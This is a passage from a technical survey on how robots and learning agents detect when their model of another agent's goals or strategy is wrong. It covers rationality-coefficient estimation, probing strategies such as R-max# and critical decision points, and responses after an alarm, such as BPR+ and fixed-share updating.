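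Naik and colleagues also removed parts of the network to find out which evidence mattered. Without the prediction error, the F1 score for the robot arms fell from 0.558 to 0.121. In Overcooked, a game where two players prepare meals together, removing the prediction error lengthened the delay only from 13.3 to 14.9 steps, while removing the comparison with recent observations lengthened it to 26.4. They suggest that a single action reveals more in continuous movement than in a game of discrete moves, where the observer has to combine evidence over time.

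Averaged across the methods, detection reduced post-switch collisions in the main experiment from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode. The benefit disappeared in a second experiment with longer episodes. An arm without a detector had 2.4 collisions after a switch and spent 5.0 steps dangerously close to the other arm, while an arm with UA-ToM had 2.6 collisions and spent 4.8 steps too close. An arm using another method detected 97.3 per cent of the switches but had 3.4 collisions and spent 13.4 steps too close. The other arm followed scripted behaviours throughout, so the experiments do not show how well any method would work with a person.

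## Detecting that no candidate goal explains the behaviour

An observer that uses inverse reinforcement learning chooses among candidate goals, and the agent may be pursuing a goal outside that set. A switch detector will miss this if the agent has behaved the same way from the start, and Bayes' rule will miss it because it only compares the candidates with one another. To detect it, robotics researchers have estimated the rationality coefficient β along with the goal. If β is low under every candidate, none of them explains the behaviour much better than chance.

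### Estimating β from behaviour

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's value under the assumed goal. Many methods fix β in advance. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates β during the interaction and calls it "model confidence", because a person whose actions look irrational may have good reasons that the model leaves out.

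Suppose the doorway observer believes that yielding is worth 1 point more to the other robot than refusing. It considers two values of β, 0.1 and 3, and starts by thinking them equally likely. The robot's probability of refusing is 1/(1 + *e*^β), which is 0.475 if β is 0.1 and 0.047 if β is 3. After one refusal, Bayes' rule gives

P(β = 0.1 | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.475) / (0.5 × 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.047) ≈ 0.91.

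Each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of the low value by 10, so three in a row raise its probability to 0.999. A yield is only 1.8 times as likely under the high value as under the low one, so it takes about four yields to cancel one refusal.

To predict the next action, the observer averages over its belief about β. At the start, it puts the probability that the robot will yield at 0.74 and goes first. After one refusal, the prediction falls to 0.56 and the observer waits. It still assumes that the robot prefers to yield, but it relies on that assumption less. It loses confidence very quickly because its starting probabilities were equal. If it had begun 99 per cent sure that β was 3, one refusal would have raised the probability of the low value only to about 9 per cent.

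Two values are too few in practice. A robot that yields at 80 per cent of meetings has a β of about 1.39 here. The evidence favours 0.1 and 3 equally when the robot refuses about 21 per cent of the time. This robot refuses 20 per cent of the time, so the observer's belief would wander between two wrong values. Fisac and colleagues use about ten values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

No single value of β counts as low in every task, because doubling all the rewards halves the β that fits the same behaviour. The observer therefore has to compare its estimate with the β it finds when the model is working well.

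### Why β has to be able to change

If the observer treats β as a constant, a long run of good predictions makes it slow to notice a problem. After 100 yields in a row, the robot would have to refuse 26 consecutive times before the observer thought the low value of β more likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a hidden state that can change over time, and let the belief drift slightly towards uniform between observations, which gradually reduces the weight of old evidence.

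Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, use a similar rule. Before each observation, they mix the current belief with the initial one:

new belief = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × initial belief.

With ε = 0.05, the doorway observer's belief in the low value of β settles at about 0.03 during a long run of yields. Two refusals in a row then raise it to 0.85, and three yields bring it back below 0.5. This quick response also means the belief can jump by chance, since a robot whose β is still 3 refuses twice in a row about once every 470 meetings.

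### Wider predictions around people

Fisac and colleagues use the estimate to keep a small quadcopter away from a person walking through the same room. The robot assumes that the person is heading for a known place by the shortest route. It calculates the probability of each possible next step, averaging over its belief about β, and does the same for later steps. The predicted positions form a narrow band leading to the goal when β is high and spread out in all directions when it is low. The planner rejects any path on which the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 1 per cent at any point, so the robot leaves more room when its model has been predicting badly.

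To test this, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the estimated β with values fixed at 0.05 and 10, and measured flight time and how close the quadcopter came to the person. In the first setting, the person walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, and all three versions kept a similar distance.

In the second setting, the person walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner. Both fixed versions came closer to the person. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. All versions kept about the same distance, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

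The robot could respond sensibly to the spill without working out what the person was avoiding. But the two fixed values were extremes, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the estimate is than a well-chosen constant. The people in the recordings also could not react to the robot.

Nakamura and Bansal apply the idea to a neural network that forecasts how another car will steer and accelerate, without using an explicit goal. The forecast is a normal distribution, and they divide its variance by β, so β = 1 leaves it unchanged and lower values widen it. They tested this on two recorded traffic scenes, with a simulated self-driving car approaching at 21 metres per second. In the first scene, a human driver began a U-turn from the right-hand lane. With the confidence estimate, the self-driving car detected a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without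 it, the car detected the danger only 10 metres before the line and crashed. In the second scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The self-driving car detected the danger at 48 metres with the estimate and at 6 metres without it, and again crashed without it.

In both scenes, confidence recovered once the network began to predict the other driver correctly. But Nakamura and Bansal chose these scenes because they expected the network to predict poorly in them, and they tuned the lowest allowed β by hand to suit both. They report no false-alarm rate, so the results do not show how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

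These predictions take a lot of computation, which used to limit robots to slow speeds and one or two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full calculation with 8,192 simulated copies of each person. Each copy receives a goal and a β drawn from the current joint belief, and a graphics processor moves all the copies at once. Predicting ten steps ahead for one person took 8 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a basic version on an ordinary processor. With five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, the system updated its predictions 11 times a second while a real robot drove among them at an average of 0.7 metres per second.

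At first, the predictions covered most of the free space and made the robot too cautious, so Lu and colleagues ruled out fast movement for anyone who was standing still. They still observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People also changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not allow for. The faster computation helps the robot react sooner, but the estimate of β doesn't show why a prediction failed.

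### Demonstrations that depend on a missing feature

Low confidence can also protect a robot from learning the wrong goal. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns from a person how to carry a cup. Each candidate goal is a set of weights on features of the arm's path, such as its distance from a laptop. The robot keeps a joint belief over the weights and β. It fixes the overall size of the weights so that β can be compared between goals.

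The robot can flag a demonstration as unexplained when the most probable β is below a threshold for every candidate goal. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold. When β is close to zero, all goals predict nearly the same random behaviour, so a demonstration that no goal explains hardly changes the robot's belief about the goal.

Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of three features (efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The table of results shows what the robot inferred in four cases.

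| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with a high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear goal, with the lowest values of β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, avoiding the laptop with a high β |
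| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from one demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

The third case is a missed detection. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. Other demonstrators took a short route past the laptop, and pooling all the demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. The fourth case is closer to a false alarm. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the path, so the best path under that formula dropped to the table immediately. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt at the goal even though the robot had the right feature.

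### Corrections by hand

A person can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. The robot then has to respond almost at once, and updating the full joint belief takes too long. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from the push itself. The robot measures how the push *u* changed the features it knows about, and calculates the smallest push *u*\* that would have had the same effect on them. Its estimate is

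β̂ = *k* / [2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)],

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight given to the person's effort. Pushing the arm straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so it gives a high β̂. A push that goes mostly sideways and lowers the cup only slightly gives a low β̂, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else.

Another 12 people made single corrections with a known purpose, which were used to calibrate the estimate. On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. From these data, the robot can calculate the probability that its features explain a new push, and it changes its weights less when this probability is low.

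A user study with 12 participants compared this method with one that always assumed some candidate goal explained the push. In two tasks, the arm carried the cup too high, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first saw the path they were supposed to teach. The researchers measured how much the features of the robot's path differed from those of the correct path, and how much the weights fluctuated during learning.

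When the feature was missing, both measures were significantly lower with the estimated β. Participants also reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could easily miss a small disadvantage.

When the robot lacked a feature for holding the cup upright, it avoided drawing false lessons from the corrections but did not learn to hold the cup upright. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) adds a way to learn the missing goal when a person and a robot control a machine together. If no known goal explains the person's input, the robot hands back control, watches the person do the task and adds the new goal to its list.

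### What a low β can mean

A low β shows that the candidate goals predict the behaviour poorly, but it has several possible causes. The agent may be careless, it may care about a feature that the observer lacks, it may plan differently from how the observer assumes, or its goal may have changed. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from an error in the Boltzmann rule itself. (Sensor errors lower the estimate too. If a camera misreads 10 per cent of actions and the observer ignores this, a β of 3 at the doorway looks like 1.8.)

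Suppose the other robot yields at half of all meetings. The best-fitting β is then zero. The robot may be choosing at random, or, as in the earlier example, its load may determine whether it yields. An observer can test this by recording the load. If the load determines the choice, five meetings are enough to favour that explanation by 32 to 1. If the load makes no difference, the robot will refuse to yield about equally often with and without one. If the observer doesn't know which feature to check, it can train a general predictor on the robot's past actions and circumstances. If the predictor does much better than chance on later meetings, the refusals aren't purely random.

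The severity of the errors is another clue. Under the Boltzmann rule, a careless agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. With two options and a β of 0.5, it chooses an option that is worse by 1 point 38 per cent of the time, and one that is worse by 5 points only 8 per cent of the time. If an agent makes supposedly serious mistakes just as often as minor ones, the observer may have misjudged how bad they are for the agent.

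With two options, the most careless agent the model allows (β = 0) chooses at random, so it picks the worse one half the time. Such an agent would refuse at seven meetings out of seven only 0.8 per cent of the time. If a loaded robot does this, the observer should doubt its assumption that a loaded robot prefers to yield.

Errors that recur in the same situations may come from carelessness in those situations rather than from a missing feature. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) allows for this by replacing the single β with a function of the state, β(*s*). The direction of the errors can help distinguish the two causes. A person who is careless near the laptop will sometimes pass too close to it and sometimes leave more room than necessary. An unmodelled wish to stay near a power socket would shift the path towards the socket every time.

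Consistent errors can also be habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that the usual model treats each deviation as separate noise, although people often deviate systematically. Their method starts with a probability distribution over whole policies and updates it as a person acts during a single episode. It predicted human behaviour as well as models trained to imitate people, with far less data. Better predictions still don't show whether a recurring action is a habit or a preference, because of the ambiguity between reward and decision rule that *Supervised Reward Inference* describes.

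A wrong assumption about planning should cause errors mainly where the agent has to look ahead. Suppose the observer assumes that the other robot plans its whole route, but the robot considers only its next move. Both assumptions lead to the same prediction when the best next move is also the first step of the best route. The predictions differ when a small delay now would save a long detour later. An observer that estimates β separately for these two kinds of choice would find a high β where the predictions agree and a low β where they differ. A missing feature would instead lower β wherever the feature mattered, including in choices that need no planning.

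When an agent's goal changes, the old goal explains the earlier actions with a high β and the later ones with a low β. If the new goal is among the candidates, a joint belief over goals and β will shift towards it, and β will rise again. If β stays low for every candidate after the change, the new goal is probably not among them. The robot in Fisac and colleagues' experiment faced this problem when people walked back to their starting point. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tries to avoid fixed lists by using foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to infer goals such as "open the oven" that change during the task.

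A high β can also be misleading. As the laptop experiment showed, a wrong goal can fit well when its features correlate with the ones the person cares about. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that even perfect predictions can come from the wrong reward. Adding more candidate goals makes an accidental fit more likely, because almost any single demonstration may fit one of them. Bobu and colleagues conclude that an observer with a rich set of candidate goals needs many varied demonstrations to detect that none of the goals is right.

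### Neglected features and unimportant ones

Recent work deals with a narrower version of the problem, in which the robot has the right feature but people neglect it when they teach. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality coefficient. The probability of a demonstrated path τ is then

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ*(τ)),

where φ*ᵢ* is the total of feature *i* along the path, θ*ᵢ* is how much the person cares about it, and β*ᵢ* is how consistently the person attends to it. Only the product of β*ᵢ* and θ*ᵢ* affects the path. If people carry a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

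The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulated paths that either optimise the feature or ignore it, and picks the set of features that people most likely neglected. A language model screens out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells people which features they probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account.

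In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations after hearing such an explanation, after watching what the robot had learned, or without any guidance. The quality of the learned behaviour changed only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rose by an average of 0.021 after the explanation, but fell by 0.016 after people had watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance. The explanation always named the neglected feature correctly, so the study tested the effect of asking but not the robot's ability to find that feature. In simulations where the robot had to find it, the robot still learned faster with this method than by asking about random features.

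A second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with questions that offer a choice between two paths. The robot discards what the earlier demonstrations suggested about neglected features, keeps what they showed about the others, and chooses the questions that should be most informative. Averaged over 20 simulated settings, its behaviour after five questions scored 13 per cent higher than with the standard method. When the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and performed worse at first.

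Both methods need a list of features that already includes the neglected one, so a robot with no measure of its distance from a person's body would never ask about that distance.

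## Probing the other agent to expose hidden errors

Probing means choosing actions partly to make the observed agent reveal how it behaves. A robot working with a person can sometimes ask for the evidence it lacks, but an observer facing another robot or a driver in the next lane usually has to act to get it. Probing is most useful when playing well keeps the observer out of the situations where its model is wrong.

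### Errors that a best response hides

Suppose the other robot at the doorway is stubborn and never yields. The observer learns this and waits at every meeting, which is its best response. Later the robot becomes responsive, meaning it yields whenever the observer went first at the previous meeting.

| What the observer did last time | Stubborn robot | Responsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Waited | Refuses | Refuses |
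| Went first | Refuses | Yields |

The observer no longer goes first, so it still sees a refusal at every meeting, and no test of this record can reveal the change. But not going first is now a serious mistake. If the observer started going first, it would lose 2 points at the first meeting and gain 1 at every meeting after that.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this effect shadowing. It caused BPR+ to miss the switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat when BPR+ did not explore. Shadowing can also cause DriftER to miss such switches, and it helps explain the mixed results of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's passive test.

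*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an operator, such as a retailer, that plans with a simulator fitted to past data. If the operator refits the simulator only to the outcomes of its usual actions, it cannot detect a change that affects only the actions it has stopped taking. If one of those actions keeps improving, the total loss from not taking it grows with the square of time. At the doorway, if an untried action gained 0.001 points in value per meeting, the observer would lose about 5 points over 100 meetings and about 500 over 1,000.

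### Drift exploration and R-max#

Most learning algorithms explore less as confidence in their policy grows, but drift exploration continues for as long as the interaction lasts. In its simplest form, the observer takes a random action with a small, fixed probability. But random actions rarely lead to a situation that takes several steps to set up. For example, an observer that randomly goes first at one meeting in ten will do so twice in a row only about once every 110 meetings.

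R-max#, from the same work by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, explores more systematically. It models the other agent as part of a Markov decision process, as MDP-CL does, and keeps a record for every state-action pair.

1. At the start, it treats every pair as unknown and assumes that each earns the highest possible reward. It computes the best policy under these assumptions, which leads it towards unknown pairs.
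2. It follows this policy and records the results. Once it has tried a pair *m* times, it replaces the assumed reward with the observed average, marks the pair as known and recomputes the policy.
3. If more than τ rounds have passed since a pair became known, it deletes that pair's record, assumes the highest reward again and recomputes the policy.

(The published pseudocode never takes the pair off the list of known pairs in step 3. An implementer has to add this, or the algorithm will reset the pair at every round and never relearn it.)

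The guarantee depends on *C*, the number of rounds the algorithm needs to try every pair *m* times with high probability. If τ is 2*C* and the opponent keeps each strategy for at least 4*C* rounds, R-max# learns the new strategy within 4*C* rounds of a switch. The worst case is a switch just after the algorithm has relearned a pair, because it then has to wait for the next cycle. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected reward comes within 2ε of the best possible after a number of rounds of the order of

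(|*S*|²|*A*|*T*³ / ε³) × log²(|*S*||*A*| / δ),

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and *T* is the number of steps it plans ahead. With four states, two actions, one step of planning, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 800,000 rounds, before any constants. The experiments lasted at most 1,000 rounds, so they have to stand on their own.

In one experiment, the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma had a 1 per cent chance each round of drawing a new strategy from Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully. In another, a buyer negotiated 500 times with a seller who switched among four pricing strategies. Some of these strategies kept to a fixed price, and others accepted less if the buyer held out. The table gives average rewards.

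| Method | Keeps exploring? | Prisoner's dilemma | Negotiation | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal player, always told the strategy | Not needed | 2.33 | 2.70 | 100% |
| R-max# combined with MDP-CL | Yes | 2.09 | 1.95 | 74.9% |
| MDP-CL with undirected exploration | Yes | 2.05 | 1.73 | 82.0% |
| R-max# alone | Yes | 1.73 | 1.91 | 70.5% |
| MDP-CL alone | No | 1.84 | 1.70 | 85.5% |

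Exploration clearly helped MDP-CL in the prisoner's dilemma. R-max# alone did worse there than plain MDP-CL because it spent too many rounds rechecking what it had already learned. Combining the two methods worked best in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the researchers chose the best settings for each method, which an observer could not do in the middle of a game.

R-max#'s performance depends heavily on τ. When a seller changed strategy once, at round 100, R-max# averaged 1.10 with τ = 20, 2.16 with τ = 100 and 1.74 with τ = 180. The original R-max, which never rechecks a known pair, averaged 1.79. Rechecking also lowers the score when an opponent's switch doesn't change the best response. For example, when an opponent switched between two mixtures of Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, R-max earned more than R-max# at every setting tested.

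### Steering people towards revealing choices

R-max# rechecks whatever it has not learned recently. An agent that probes deliberately instead looks for situations where its candidate models make different predictions. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) describes early work on driving in which a robot car planned the path that would reveal the most about another driver's style.

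Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for what they call critical decision points. These are states in which a person's next action depends strongly on the person's goal. For each state *s*, the robot adds up the disagreement between every pair of candidate goals,

*M*(*s*) = Σ *D*(π*ᵢ*(· | *s*), π*ⱼ*(· | *s*)),

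where π*ᵢ* gives the action probabilities expected under goal *i*, and *D* is a distance such as total variation. A state counts as critical when *M* exceeds a threshold. For the stubborn and responsive robots, *M* is 0 after the observer has waited and 1 after it has gone first.

At each turn, the robot simulates several moves ahead, including the person's likely replies. It scores each simulated future on task progress and on how revealing the final state would be. It then takes the first step towards the best one and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

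In the cooking experiment, the robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 recipes, many of which share steps. The robot favoured steps that many recipes need, such as fetching water, so the person soon had to do something specific to one recipe. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The new method added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that maximised information gain and 11.0 for one that updated its beliefs without steering the person. A version of the new method that ignored earlier actions when it looked for critical points added 9.5.

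In the other experiment, a seeker robot had to catch a hider robot that was following one of several hidden routes. In a physical test with six routes and five trials for each, the seeker needed 27 steps on average. Searching at random took 39 more steps, and approaching the hider whenever it was visible took 24 more.

These tests favoured the method, because the simulated cook followed recipes the robot already knew and one of the researchers played the person in the physical trials. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. Their earlier paper, *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), allows the goal to change. The robot infers a change of goal when none of the sets of past actions it is tracking fits any known recipe. It then keeps the past actions most likely to be useful for the new goal and resumes steering.

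A probe chosen for disagreement among the candidates may miss an error they all share. If every candidate predicted that the doorway robot would refuse after the observer went first, *M* would be zero there, giving the planner no reason to test that prediction. R-max# would still test it eventually, because its schedule doesn't depend on a list of candidates.

### When a probe is worth its cost

Suppose the observer is waiting at every meeting, and there is a probability *q* that the stubborn robot has become responsive. *N* meetings remain, and we assume no further change. The observer can go first once, then wait at the next meeting and watch. If the robot has not changed, this costs 2 points. If it has, the robot yields at the second meeting. The observer then has to pay another 2 points to restart the pattern, because it has just waited, and earns 1 point at each later meeting, for a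 total of *N* − 7. The probe pays on average when

*q*(*N* − 7) − 2(1 − *q*) > 0, or *N* > 2/*q* + 5.

A bolder observer would go first twice in a row. It would lose 4 points if the robot had not changed and gain *N* − 3 if it had, so the expected gain from this probe is positive when *N* > 4/*q* − 1.

| Chance that the robot has changed | Meetings needed if the observer goes first once and watches | Meetings needed if it goes first twice |
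|---|---|---|
| 1% | 205 | 399 |
| 5% | 45 | 79 |
| 10% | 25 | 39 |
| 50% | 9 | 7 |

The bolder probe is better only when the chance of a change is above one third.

The same payoffs suggest how often to probe. If the robot becomes responsive after *D* meetings on average, and the observer probes every τ meetings, it loses about 2*D*/τ points on unnecessary probes and τ/2 points through late detection. The total is lowest when τ = 2√*D*. For *D* = 500, the observer should probe every 45 meetings, and it loses about 45 points per change. An observer that probes at random does best with one probe every 32 meetings on average, but still loses about 63 points, because some of the gaps between probes are long. The difference favors a schedule like that of R-max# over random probing.

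A probe is useful only if its result could change what the observer does. Suppose the observer goes first at every meeting and earns an average of 0.4 points, but has never seen how the robot behaves after the observer waits twice in a row. Even if the robot always yielded then, waiting at two meetings and going first at the third would earn an average of only a third of a point per meeting, which is less than 0.4. The observer therefore has no reason to test its model of that situation, even though the model may be wrong.

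Parikh and colleagues also value data by its effect on reward instead of by the amount of information gained. They prove that detecting a change always risks some loss, because testing an inferior action reduces reward if nothing has changed. They therefore set a limit on the expected loss and experiment on a random sample of units for a fixed period. In their simulation of vending machines with expensive stocking mistakes, these experiments usually did best when demand had shifted at many machines, but learning passively from ordinary sales did better when it had shifted at only a few. A company with robots at many doorways could similarly let a few of them probe and share the results.

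### Probes that harm or annoy the partner

These calculations count only the observer's losses, but the other agent may lose too, and a person may feel threatened. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a robot car trying to move into an occupied lane. If it waits, the driver in that lane keeps a steady speed and the robot learns nothing about the driver. If it starts to move over, a cautious driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate. But participants said they felt unsafe when the cars were very close.

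Chen and colleagues therefore give the robot a bonus for actions that should change its belief, multiplied by the probability that a careful human expert would take the same action in that situation. In preliminary simulations, a robot car that explored was more efficient than one that did not, and the expert's guidance also made it safer. The models came from only ten drivers, whom the researchers told to act aggressively or cautiously.

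Another answer is to probe with actions that the observer can undo. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent for a cooking game in which its partner could prepare only some of the recipes. Without being programmed to probe, the agent learned to pick up an ingredient and watch the partner before putting anything on the plate, which it could not undo. Partners picked up an ingredient of their own after a median of 12 steps if they could use the agent's ingredient, and after 29 if they could not. In 97.5 per cent of the episodes in which the agent used the plate, it first waited for the partner to handle a suitable ingredient. When the agent guessed wrong and picked up an unsuitable ingredient, it switched to a suitable one 61 per cent of the time, but only 21 per cent of those episodes succeeded.

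Twenty-five people also played with the NestRL agent and with an earlier adaptive agent. With the NestRL agent, they completed 80 per cent of dishes and rated their irritation and discouragement at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 52 per cent and 6.2 with the earlier agent. This compares two complete agents, so it does not isolate the effect of probing, but it suggests that people can accept an agent that takes the initiative if it helps them finish the job. The robot's probes in the recipe experiment also helped with the job, because most of them were steps the cook needed anyway.

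### Probes that change the behaviour they measure

Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) warn in *An Exploration Strategy Facing Non-Stationary Agents* that blind exploration is dangerous because the other agent may respond to a probe by changing its strategy. For example, the type described earlier cooperates until the observer defects and then, with probability 0.5, starts defecting permanently. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and 100 rounds left, the observer would gain 1 point from a single test defection but lose 99 on average as a result.

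If the reaction is temporary, the observer can account for it by including its own last action in the state, as MDP-CL does in repeated games. Without that information, if the observer probed a responsive robot at 10 well-spaced meetings out of 100, the robot would seem to yield at random 10 per cent of the time.

The observer can also withdraw and watch what the other agent does after its initial reaction. In the hide-and-seek experiment, a seeker that kept approaching the hider triggered repeated evasive moves, and its estimate of the hider's route became inaccurate. The more successful seeker showed itself briefly to push the hider towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. This worked because the hider always returned to its original route. A person who abandoned the plan after being spotted would have misled the seeker. In *Active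 Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), probing beat passive learning in simulated driving, but the method has the same weakness because it treats the driver's behaviour model as fixed. The paper proposes that future systems learn how people adapt to being probed.

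## Choosing what to do after an alarm

After an alarm, and perhaps a probe or two, the observer has to decide what to change. The table lists its five broad options, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Response | Cause it suits | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and gather more data | Chance, or a number estimated from too few observations | Evidence against the model keeps growing |
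| Give recent data more weight | Drift | The estimate jumps about while the agent behaves steadily, or lags behind after a switch |
| Switch to a stored model | A switch to a strategy the observer has met before | The observer's belief keeps moving from one stored model to another |
| Learn a new model | A switch to an unfamiliar strategy, or misspecification | The new model nearly duplicates an old one, or fails the same tests |
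| Fall back on a safe policy | An unknown cause, or possible deception | Rewards are steady but lower than a predictable agent would allow |

The observer can give recent data more weight by multiplying the weight of every past observation by a number λ at each step. *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2022) gives 0.9 to 0.99 as typical values. Suppose the doorway observer uses 0.95 and the other robot's probability of yielding falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The estimate drops below 2/3, where waiting becomes better, after about 12 meetings on average. An observer that pooled 100 earlier meetings with the new ones would take 80 meetings. But with λ = 0.95, the estimate also falls below 2/3 about 3 per cent of the time when the robot has not changed. With λ = 0.99 that almost never happens, but the delay is about 59 meetings.

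Learning a new model helps with misspecification only if the new model can represent something the old one could not, such as the effect of the robot's load.

The observer may also need to know whether the other agent has changed its mind or cannot do what the model expects. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) represents a partner by a list of what it can and cannot do. The method draws possible lists at random, plans the task under each one, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. When it was applied to 225 recorded games by 15 people, hardly any list passed, so the estimate often did not change. For the three kinds of partner tested, it got 46 to 75 per cent of the capabilities wrong, whereas guessing would get half wrong. Comparing each list with a varied set of plans reduced the error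 to between 27 and 39 per cent. A model may therefore stay the same only because the observer's update rule produced no replacement.

### How a library of models grows

When BPR+ meets a run of rewards that no stored strategy explains, it starts to learn a new one. Like MDP-CL, it explores for a number of rounds, learns a model of the opponent and computes the best policy against it. It then has to work out what rewards to expect from each policy against each strategy, because it recognises strategies by their rewards. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort these performance models into four groups. Suppose BPR+ knows Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, and has just learned Bully, which always defects:

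- **Old policies against old strategies.** The library already holds these four models.
- **Old policies against the new strategy.** Always cooperating earns 0 per round against Bully, and playing Pavlov earns 0 and 1 alternately.
- **The new policy against the new strategy.** Always defecting earns 1 per round against Bully.
- **The new policy against old strategies.** Always defecting soon earns 1 per round against Tit-for-Tat, and 4 and 1 alternately against Pavlov.

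BPR+ simulates each missing combination of policy and opponent strategy and fits a normal distribution to the rewards. Each new strategy comes with a new response policy, so adding one to a library of *k* strategies requires 2*k* + 1 new performance models. Without the models of the new policy against the old strategies, an observer that was defecting against Bully could not recognise a return to Pavlov. Even with them, it would have to explore to notice a return to Tit-for-Tat.

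In one experiment, the opponent played Tit-for-Tat, Bully, Pavlov and Bully again, for 100 rounds each, and BPR+ knew every strategy except Bully. When Bully first appeared, BPR+'s beliefs and rewards began to oscillate, and it took about 60 rounds to notice the new strategy and learn it. When Bully returned at round 300, BPR+ took about 3 rounds to choose the right policy.

If the opponent switched strategies halfway through the learning phase, the library would gain a mixture of the two, which the opponent may never play. False alarms add near-copies of existing strategies. These do little harm to decisions, since the agent responds to them in the same way as to the originals, but they increase the simulation needed for every later addition.

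### Fixed-share updating

An observer can also do without an alarm, by never letting any candidate's weight fall too low to recover. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses an algorithm called fixed share for this. After the other agent takes action *a*, the observer updates the weight *w* of each candidate *c* in two steps:

*w̃*(*c*) ∝ *w*(*c*) × P(*a* | *c*)^η,

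*w*_new(*c*) = (1 − α) *w̃*(*c*) + α/*K*.

Here *K* is the number of candidates, and the learning rate η sets how strongly each action affects the weights. When η = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step divides a fraction α of the total weight equally among the candidates, much as Nakamura and Bansal mix the initial belief about β back into the current one.

The courteous robot yields with probability 0.9 and the hurried one with probability 0.3. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, the weight of the hurried type settles at about 0.04 during a long run of yields. One refusal raises it to 0.23 and a second to 0.66, so the observer changes its response after two refusals. With Bayes' rule alone, it would need 29 refusals after a run of 50 yields. A robot that is still courteous refuses twice in a row about once every 110 meetings, and the observer then waits needlessly. But the next yield gives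 the courteous type the larger weight again, so the observer loses only about 0.7 points by the mistake.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee. Compare the observer with an ideal one that always uses the best candidate and changes candidate *m* − 1 times in *T* steps. If α is well chosen, the observer's extra prediction loss is at most of the order of

√(*T*(*m* ln *K* + *m* ln(*T*/*m*))).

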